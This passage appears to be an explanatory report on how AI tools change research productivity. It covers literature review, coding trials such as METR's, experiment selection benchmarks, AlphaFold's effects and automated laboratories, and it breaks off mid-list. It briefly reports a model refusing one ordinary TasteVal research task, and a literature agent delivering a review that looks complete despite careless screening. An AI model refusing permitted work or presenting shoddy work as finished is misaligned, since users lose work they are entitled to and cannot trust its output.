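Literature work could matter more than its 40 hours suggest, because what researchers know limits which ideas they can have. In 2009 Benjamin Jones called one form of this limit the burden of knowledge. Each generation of researchers has more to learn but roughly the same number of hours to learn it in, so each person masters a smaller share. Researchers can study longer before they start, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also specialise more narrowly and work in bigger teams, which takes coordination. Wang and colleagues cite this argument along with newer work on the "pivot penalty", the difficulty scientists have branching into unfamiliar fields.

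Each member of the battery team reads for four hours a week, which at half an hour per paper is about 400 papers a year. If the field publishes 20,000 relevant papers a year (again an illustrative number), each researcher reads 2% of them. When the field's output doubles, that share falls to 1%, and AI is adding to the number of new papers. With AI summaries that take five minutes each to read, a researcher could cover six times as many papers in the same time.

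The burden of knowledge is one possible reason for diminishing returns to research (β). If AI eased it, research would get harder more slowly, which over decades could be worth far more than saving ten hours a week. But this depends on what people understand after reading a summary, because some of the hours AI saves are hours researchers would have spent learning. In Egan and colleagues' comparison, the researcher who read without AI spent longer on the papers and could then judge them faster.

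### Joining distant ideas

AI might also get round the burden by making connections that no specialist has read widely enough to see. Many inventions combine ideas that already existed separately. Edison thought of a domestic lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. When the Hubble telescope's first images came back blurred, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening.

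Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, give both examples and then build a model of what AI would do to such combinations. Firms in the model choose a distance *d* between the ideas they try to join. Greater distance makes success rarer but more valuable. AI does a share α of the research tasks, and in the baseline version each attempt succeeds at a rate proportional to

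*exp(−d ÷ (1 + 2α))*

Raising α from zero to one half makes success about 1.6 times as frequent at a distance of 1 and about 4.5 times as frequent at a distance of 3. The model therefore assumes that AI is especially helpful for distant combinations, and it tests whether firms would use that help to try more distant ones.

In the baseline, firms try more distant combinations as AI does more of the tasks, but once it does about 80% of them, firms choose safer, closer combinations. This is because a successful firm earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation displaces it. AI speeds up its competitors too, and a distant combination gives them more new openings to exploit, so the firm has less time to profit from it. With another set of parameters, firms switch to closer combinations when AI does about 25% of the tasks. Knowledge growth keeps rising beyond that point because small discoveries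 arrive more often, but it peaks when AI does about 70% of the tasks and then slows.

These percentages change too much with the parameters to be forecasts. The turn disappears if distant discoveries open up no more follow-up work than close ones. The mechanism also relies on firms competing for monopoly profits, which fits drug companies better than university departments. Still, the model shows that AI can make distant combinations easier without leading to more of them.

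The data so far are mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of natural science papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. They also cite a study which found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased after AlphaFold2 was released. AI may widen research when it supplies missing data and narrow it when it mostly ranks existing papers. Zhao and colleagues found some support for the narrowing effect. In papers with invented references, which probably contain other AI suggestions, even the real references favoured authors who were already prominent. A tool that favours well-known work is badly suited to finding obscure results in distant fields.

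### Reviews that look complete

A literature agent that fails usually still delivers a finished review. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one that gathered 8,729 papers with 15 broad searches. Fewer than half had an abstract, so the agent screened the others by title alone. It then sorted the papers into groups that were no better than random. Its review reported that 4% of the papers had met the criteria, a low rate that mostly reflects how much irrelevant material it had collected rather than strict selection. The agent opened only a few papers, including the review article most worth reading, and spent most of its effort on the rest.

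Recall counts every paper equally, so it doesn't capture the harm of missing a decisive one. Suppose the battery team asks about an additive, and AI finds 19 of the 20 studies on it but misses the one showing that it breaks down in heat. The team spends two weeks of experiments, or 240 hours, finding this out. If AI saves 10 hours of literature work a week, it takes 24 weeks to make up the lost time, and longer to make up for the wasted materials too. People also miss decisive papers, perhaps more often, so a fair comparison needs to measure how often people and AI each miss them.

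A review can also mislead even if it finds every paper. If 15 of the 20 studies tested only two battery cells each, "most studies found an improvement" would be true but would still make the team far too confident. Medicine has checklists that catch weak studies, and AI can fill them in well. In a field without such checklists, someone who knows how the experiments work has to read the papers, so AI may not save as much time there as it does in medical reviews.

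## Writing research code

The battery team spends 80 of its 400 weekly hours writing code. It needs a simulation of how a cell ages, programs that control the charging equipment, a pipeline that collects and cleans the measurements, and scripts that analyse them. The project uses code at almost every stage, and a fault in one script can stop an experiment or spoil its results.

Coding is also the research task with the most controlled evidence on AI. Programmers usually work through lists of separate jobs, so experimenters can decide at random which jobs a programmer may do with AI. Economists can also follow thousands of programmers for years, because version-control systems record the author and date of every change. In product design, experimental evidence on time savings is still limited, according to *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026). However,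 most of the programmers in the coding studies write general software rather than code for experiments, which limits how much the results tell us about research.

### The trial of early 2025

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial in which programmers built a web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, finished about 56% faster. But a basic web server is an easy case for AI, because similar code probably appeared many times in its training data and the server didn't have to fit into an existing program.

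METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tested AI on ordinary work instead. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that job.

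Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their hours, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens. They finished 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

With AI, the jobs took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, a speed-up of 0.84, but the developers thought it had taken about 80 minutes, a speed-up of 1.25. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

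The screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years. The study had only 16 developers, so the evidence for any single cause is weak.

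It is still unclear why the developers didn't notice the slowdown. They were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take long, so poor judgment of time doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Nate Rush, one of the trial's researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work doesn't fully explain it. Some developers said that coding with AI took less effort, and an hour of easier work may feel shorter. Their belief about how AI affected their speed was off by about 40 percentage points. That gap comes from one small group using one generation of tools, so an estimator can't subtract 40 points from the result of every other survey, but a reported speed-up needs other evidence behind it.

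### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

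These estimates are probably too low. More developers than before turned the trial down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and those who expected the most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred some as well. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had not submitted some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

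For example, suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so the true saving is 1.5 hours out of 10, or 15%. If the developer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while waiting for an agent, found it hard to say how long a job had taken.

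The refusals show that developers value AI, but they don't measure the speed-up. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. METR is considering a design in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also help, but the tasks would again be artificial, as in the earlier trials.

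### From more code to finished software

Economists have avoided the recruitment problem by studying programmers' ordinary work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest comparison of coding tools, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The economists identified when each developer started using a tool and compared that developer's activity with a similarly active developer's activity from exactly one year earlier. The earlier date matters because many people in a present-day comparison group would be using AI without leaving any trace.

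They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole job and return the result for review. The table shows how much each generation increased developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after they began using it. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request asks others to accept changes into a project, and a release is a finished version for users.

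| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not measured |
| All three together | about +1,630% | +180% | +150% | +50% | +30% |

So developers with all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as much code but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of stages, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking and design decisions. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

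*(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)*

The economists chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete. The 228% increase in lines makes *A* 3.28, and the formula predicts 54% more files, compared with an actual increase of 51%. Applying it four more times gives 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. As *A* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so even unlimited code could raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. The exponent −3 corresponds to the bottleneck parameter (θ) and implies a much stronger limit than the medium value of −1. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. It also leaves out the most obvious response to a bottleneck, developers moving their own time to the slow stages.

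Developers were not randomly assigned these tools and may adopt one just when they are about to get busy. To see how large this bias could be, the economists ran the same analysis for Docker, a popular coding tool without AI. Docker users made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for users of interactive agents. The effect on releases is less certain. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published 29% more releases, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

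Releasing more apps didn't increase use either. Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are poor, or users have no time to find them.

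Companies show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. After a firm introduced agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished jobs and projects didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer, included more comments and more often ended with a request for changes. The effects on code are smaller than in the GitHub study partly because they are averages over everyone in the firm, including engineers who hardly used the agents.

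*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 GitHub developers published in *Science*, reports the smallest effect. It uses a program that recognises AI-written code. In the preprint, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) explain that they started with functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) that people had written. They had one language model describe each function in English and a second write a new function from the description, then trained the program to tell the two versions apart. They then compared each developer's output in quarters with more and less AI-written code.

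In late 2024, AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the US, according to IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*. Developers' output of code had risen by only 3.6% as a result. Most of the AI's functions had probably replaced ones that people would otherwise have written, and the time saved may have gone into work that GitHub doesn't record.

### Why the estimates differ

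The estimates range from a 19% slowdown to 17 times as much code, partly because of the age of the tools. The *Science* figures describe 2024, when most developers used autocomplete and chatbots. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the best-known experiments on AI and productivity also tested these older tools. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Models have become much better since then, so any speed-up reported in these studies is likely to be out of date.

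AI also helps less when the programmer already knows the code. In METR's first trial, the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. Researchers, however, often write new code or work with code they don't know. A doctoral student may start an analysis from scratch or inherit a script from someone who has left, and AI could save a lot of time in both cases. Becker and colleagues say the trial's result is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

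The evidence on whether programming experience helps is less clear. In the *Science* study, only experienced developers gained significantly, while Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers. Both results can be true, because a senior developer may publish little code on GitHub. Also, a developer who goes from one commit a week to two gains 100% with very little extra work.

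The choice of measure can even make a slowdown look like a speedup. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a job to take, but the jobs took longer than they did without AI. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree.

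Studies also differ in how much of the checking they include. METR counted the time developers spent on changes after review, but not the reviewers' time. Chen and Stratton's data include the reviewers, who turned out to be the bottleneck. Some problems appear even later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that autonomous agents sped up only projects that were new to AI, but made code more complex and raised the number of automatic warnings in all projects. Complex code is harder to change, so working faster now can slow a project later.

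A laboratory may avoid part of the review bottleneck because often only the author reads a research script, but then nobody else catches its mistakes. Users may notice a bug in an app when it crashes, but a simulation that uses the wrong unit can run without crashing and produce a false result. To trust its AI-written code, the battery team has to spend time on checks it may previously have skipped.

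### What scientists believe

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. This group is closer to scientists than the developers in these other studies, but the survey measured beliefs about AI's effect on all of a person's work, not just coding. The median respondent said they did tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

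Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents put the value of their work at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

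### Where a saved hour goes

Suppose AI lets a battery researcher finish a script in three hours instead of four, including the time spent checking it. The effect on growth depends on how the researcher uses the saved hour.

The researcher could use the saved hour to run another experiment if the charging equipment is free, but none of these studies would count that experiment. A trial like METR's would record only that the script took an hour less. The GitHub studies would find no gain because the amount of code would be unchanged, so they could miss the benefit that matters most for research.

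Researchers might also spend the saved hour improving their code, for instance by writing tests that catch a wrong unit. In METR's second trial, some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Any such extra work makes the time saving look smaller than it is. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Counts of warnings reveal some faults but don't show whether a simulation is right.

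GitHub records do show when developers spend the hour on additional projects, but not whether those projects were worth doing. AI makes many things quick enough to try, such as an interactive display of the team's measurements that would once have taken a week. METR (2026) calls work a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and if it adds much less value than you would expect from the time it would have taken without AI.

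The hour may also produce nothing, if the researcher waits for an agent, goes home earlier or writes a program that nobody uses. METR's screen recordings capture idle time during a job but not after it. In company data, an idle hour looks the same as an hour stuck in review, since neither leads to a finished project. The app store figures suggest that a lot of additional software goes unused, but they don't cover programs that people write for their own laboratory.

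The apparent speed-up also depends on how people use the time they save. Suppose AI halves the time the battery team spends on all its coding. A week's work from before AI then takes 360 hours instead of 400, a speed-up of 1.11. If the team instead keeps coding for 80 hours and writes twice as much code, the new week's work would have taken 480 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.20. METR shows that the gain in value lies between these two figures if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time well. If the team has little use for more code, the gain is close to 1.11.

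The range widens as AI improves. If AI made coding five times as fast, the two figures would be 1.19 and 1.80. Asking researchers how long last week's work would have taken without AI gives the higher figure, which is probably one reason people in METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value. Timing the jobs the team did before it had AI gives the lower figure, so an estimator who wants to be cautious should start with those timings.

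## Choosing hypotheses and designing experiments

The battery team spends 40 hours a week, or about 7% of its budget, on choosing hypotheses and designing experiments. Running the experiments takes another 53%. If AI did all the planning for free but no better than the researchers, the team would save 7% of its costs. If AI instead chose experiments so well that the team needed half as many to get the same results, the team would save about 27%. The second saving is larger because each badly chosen experiment wastes the materials, equipment time and analysis that go into it.

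Suppose the team has a list of 1,000 possible additives, 20 of which would work, and can test 50 (again illustrative numbers). If it chooses at random, it will find 1 on average. With a laboratory twice as large, it could test 100 and find 2. Suppose instead that an AI ranks the whole list and puts half of the good additives in the top 50. The team then finds 10 with the laboratory it already has. It would need to run 500 tests to find that many by random choice.

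Real teams don't choose at random, so we shouldn't expect a tenfold gain. If the researchers' own judgement would have put 5 good additives in the top 50, the AI only doubles what they find. Estimating the gain therefore requires knowing how well people choose without AI, which laboratories rarely record.

### Testing the most promising candidates first

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) built an economic model of this kind of ranking, which they call prioritised search, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. Research in the model is a search through combinations, such as all the molecules that chemists could make from a set of parts. If each part can be included or left out, 30 parts give more than a billion combinations. A predictive model, which can be a theory, a scientist's intuition or an AI, gives each combination a probability of success, *q*. Each test costs *c*, and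 a success is worth 1.

The laboratory should test the candidates in order of probability. It should stop when one succeeds, or when the next candidate's *q* is lower than *c*, because that test would cost more than it is likely to return. If it is willing to test up to *n* candidates, then:

*chance of a discovery = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)*

*average number of tests = 1 + (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + …, with n terms*

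The second formula adds up the probabilities that the laboratory reaches each test, which happens only if all the earlier tests have failed.

Suppose a test costs 5% of what a success is worth, so an additive is worth testing only if its chance of success is above 5%. Without any ranking, every additive has a 2% chance, and the project never starts. A predictive model that gives the top five candidates chances of 30%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% makes the first four worth testing. If the team tests them in order until one succeeds, it has a 53% chance of a discovery and needs 2.8 tests on average. If a sharper model puts the top three at 50%, 20% and 4%, only two are worth testing, but the chance of a discovery rises to 60% and the average number of tests falls to 1.5.

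Better prediction can therefore lead to either more or fewer experiments. In this example, it first created a project that needed laboratory work and then reduced the amount of that work. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not appear unless laboratories invest in testing capacity, because hypotheses that arrive faster wait longer to be tested. Faster tests also make it more practical to test candidates one at a time and stop after a success, whereas a laboratory that tests many at once to save time pays for all of them. This is part of the case for automated laboratories, in which an AI picks each hypothesis and a robot tests it.

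Testing candidates in order of probability alone isn't always best. If two candidates have the same expected value, the laboratory should first test the one that is less likely to work but worth more, because a success would end the search. Testing an unlikely candidate in a part of the search space with little data can also be useful, because the result will improve later predictions.

### When the test is a poor guide

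In the basic version of this model, a candidate that passes its test works, but most research tests are less reliable. Drug researchers test molecules on isolated proteins, then on cells and animals, because they can't try thousands of them on patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, use the term "predictive validity" for the correlation between the results of such a test and the outcome that matters. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates in exactly the right order, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

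They modelled drug discovery as a series of such filters and compared the effect of better filters with the effect of screening more candidates. For much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1, for example from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the success rate of the chosen candidates more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, screening more barely helped. Using several weaker filters was a poor substitute for using one good one. In one comparison, a single filter with a correlation of 0.9 required screening 14 candidates for each good one found, compared with 33 for two filters at 0.7 and 70 for three at 0.6.

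The same kind of calculation works for the battery team's ranking, assuming that scores and true quality both follow a bell curve:

| Correlation between ranking and true quality | Good additives in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | about 6 |
| 0.7 | about 10 |

The predictions of the AI that found 10 good additives would therefore need a correlation of about 0.7 with how the additives perform in real use. That is hard to achieve because AI often learns from the results of quick tests. If the team's quick test heats cells to age them in a week, an AI trained on its results learns which additives survive the heat. If the test results have a correlation of only 0.4 with performance over ten years of ordinary use, even an AI that predicted them perfectly would have a correlation of 0.4 with that performance. The team might gain more from an AI that helped it design a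 better quick test.

Scannell and Bosley developed the argument to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory tools became far more productive. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. They suggest that diseases with good laboratory models got good treatments, which left researchers working on diseases whose models predict badly. Their simulation shows that a small fall in validity could cancel out a huge gain in the number of candidates screened, but it doesn't show that this happened. Still, it is a good reason not to use the number of candidates an AI can screen as a measure of how much it speeds up research.

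### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best direct measurement of how well AI chooses experiments. It sets eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model being tested proposes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The model then reads the report and proposes the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI chip and up to 120 hours in total.

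Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After a paid literature review of 4 to 16 hours, at least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits. The best attempt was the standard for comparison. If that expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

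Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. This slower trend matters more to a laboratory that mainly wants better final results.

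Everyone used the same coding agent, so the differences in performance came from choosing experiments and interpreting results rather than from writing code. If an estimate already counts the gains from coding, using an ordinary benchmark that mixes coding with these other skills would count some gains twice. Using a separate coding agent doesn't seem to have held the models back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

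If a multiplier of 2.3 applied to batteries, and the team's own choices were as good as the best expert's, the team could get the results of its current experiments for 23% of its present budget instead of 53%. It would then progress about 1.4 times as fast per dollar, or about 1.07 and 1.7 times as fast at the two ends of the confidence interval.

The result may not carry over to batteries or biology. Scoring a submission in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise, whereas a cell biologist may wait weeks for an ambiguous result. Biologists also rarely have a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop could be due to chance and the experts could see the scoring method when they did the tasks.

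Noisy results would also expose a weakness in how the models work. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This does limited harm when the scoring is precise, but in a biology laboratory it could lead a team to pursue differences that don't exist.

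AI models may also have an advantage in AI research because so much of the work is public and written in code. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best models' error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the minimum that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result well doesn't need to run the experiment. AI might predict the results of chemistry experiments much less accurately if the details that determine them aren't written down.

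None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most combined or adjusted known methods. But the experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may simply reward good use of existing methods. The results don't show how often AI has original ideas in research that needs them.

### Research ideas from AI and from people

TasteVal gives every participant the problem. Choosing a problem is harder to score because it can take years to find out whether the choice was good. Most evaluators therefore ask experts instead, but experts often disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimates that researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. A model that matched the labels at that rate would be doing about as well as a researcher.

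The best-known blind comparison of AI and human research ideas dates from 2024. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 researchers in language processing write and review ideas, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing which came from AI. The AI ideas scored higher for novelty, averaging 5.64 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

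*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI had a considerable advantage. It generated many ideas and a ranking step picked the best, while each person contributed one. This is a fair test for a laboratory that wants a few good ideas and can easily generate thousands, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the average AI idea.

The team then tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 experts, who spent roughly 100 hours carrying out each one. Blind reviewers then scored the finished projects. The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The experts had changed details of the experiments but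 not the proposed methods, so they probably didn't make the AI's ideas worse.

These results describe models from 2024 and shouldn't be used to estimate what AI can do now. But they do show that opinions of an untested idea can be poor predictors of how well it will work. A laboratory that had funded the ideas with the best reviews would have spent about 100 hours on each before learning how well it worked.

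Newer evaluations do more to address this problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with papers published in 2026, and its reviewers also rate each idea's feasibility and chance of success. They labelled human work as AI-generated in 39% of their reviews, so they can't reliably recognise AI writing, which makes it harder for prejudice against AI to affect the scores.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) measured how closely AI ideas matched the decisions behind real papers. The AI's best idea for each paper matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method. So the AI often chose a similar broad topic but proposed to study it differently. A different method isn't necessarily worse, and nobody carried out the AI's proposed studies to compare the results.

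AI-generated ideas also resemble one another. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), ideas from AI agents covered 7.5% less breadth than human papers in the same research areas. Using different agents or language models reduced the overlap but didn't remove it. This loss is small for a single laboratory but could be larger for a whole field, because if a hundred laboratories ask similar models what to try, some will run nearly the same experiment. An estimate that multiplies one laboratory's gain by a hundred would miss this duplication.

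### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is the clearest case of a large gain on one narrow task. Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, and fifty years of such work produced about 130,000 distinct structures. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold2 structure predictions, and a year later the free database held more than 200 million. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, class AlphaFold as a strong design aid and contrast it with tools for generating research questions, whose effects are subtler. Most proteins had no experimental structure in 2021, so economists could compare research on those proteins, for which the predictions added new information, with research on proteins whose structures were already known.

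Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that scientists kept solving protein structures experimentally at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release, at least up to early 2024. AlphaFold's predictions are not perfect substitutes for these experiments, because a protein changes shape when it binds to a drug or another protein, and AlphaFold2 typically predicts only its default shape. But scientists did use the predictions to speed up their experiments. The usual way to interpret X-ray data starts from a similar known structure, which often didn't exist for unusual proteins. By early 2024, when scientists solved new structures of unusual proteins with this method, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

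Hill and Stein then counted papers on other questions, such as what a protein does in the cell. Papers on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 16–25% relative to papers on proteins that already had one, and by 35–40% by 2024. Some of this relative increase may have come from scientists who would otherwise have studied a better-known protein, so the figures are better evidence of a shift in what scientists study than of an increase in total research.

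It is less certain whether AlphaFold also led experimenters to new kinds of protein. Bazzichi and colleagues describe two theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI of limited power mainly makes familiar topics easier to study, and only a more capable AI leads scientists to new questions. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found the first pattern in data on about 530,000 proteins. Where AlphaFold2 predicted the whole protein with high confidence, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41%, and the number of further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase. Scientists found more new shapes of known proteins and more complexes with other molecules, but fewer entirely new folds. Future AI systems will learn from these experiments, so they may get richer data about a narrower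 range of proteins.

The 41% rise is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures barely changed. Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, and scientists may have moved from the poorly predicted group to the well-predicted one. But such a move should have raised the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for the proteins that scientists went on to solve, and Hill and Stein found that this average stayed roughly constant. The size of the shift is therefore still in doubt.

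Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, followed researchers who built on AlphaFold2. Those researchers submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than a comparison group in structural biology, but published only 2.5% more papers, while laboratories published 5.1% more. Papers that built on AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, and AlphaFold-related research was 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent. These are associations. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match the researchers with similar colleagues, but scientists who adopt a new tool early may be more productive anyway.

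AlphaFold's apparent effect on patents also depends on what it is compared with. Google DeepMind (2025) reports the patent result relative to typical work in structural biology. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also compared AlphaFold2 with other leading new methods in the field, which had a similar association with patents. Crediting AlphaFold with the whole increase assumes that researchers would otherwise have used only ordinary methods.

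Drug discovery has changed less so far. One of the first steps towards a new drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no detectable shift in these tests towards proteins whose structure AlphaFold had revealed, though their estimates are imprecise and run only to 2024. Drug companies also keep much of this work secret. Isomorphic Labs, for example, uses AlphaFold's successors to design drugs, and its tests would appear in the data only if the company published them.

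Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that a structure alone isn't enough to start a drug project, since researchers still have to do the other steps in Jones's cancer example, such as working out what the protein does. A shortage of suitable proteins doesn't seem to be the reason. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Five years may also be too short a time to see the results, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*.

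## Running experiments and analysing data

The battery team spends 120 hours a week running experiments and 60 hours analysing the results. The two tasks belong together in an estimate because the analysis depends on data from the experiments. If AI halved the time the analysis takes, the team would save 30 hours a week but would wait just as long for its measurements.

Experiments account for 53% of the team's budget, but only 20% of the budget pays the people who run them. Even if robots did all 120 hours of this work for free, the team would save at most that 20%, and real robots would add to equipment costs. To gain more, the team would have to get more results from the same equipment, for example by running it at night.

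### How an automated laboratory works

An automated (or "self-driving") laboratory connects robots and instruments to software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. For the battery team, the basic cycle in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would look like this:

1. The software turns the results so far into a model that predicts how many charging cycles a cell will survive with each mix of additives, and how uncertain each prediction is.
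2. It selects the next mixes to test.
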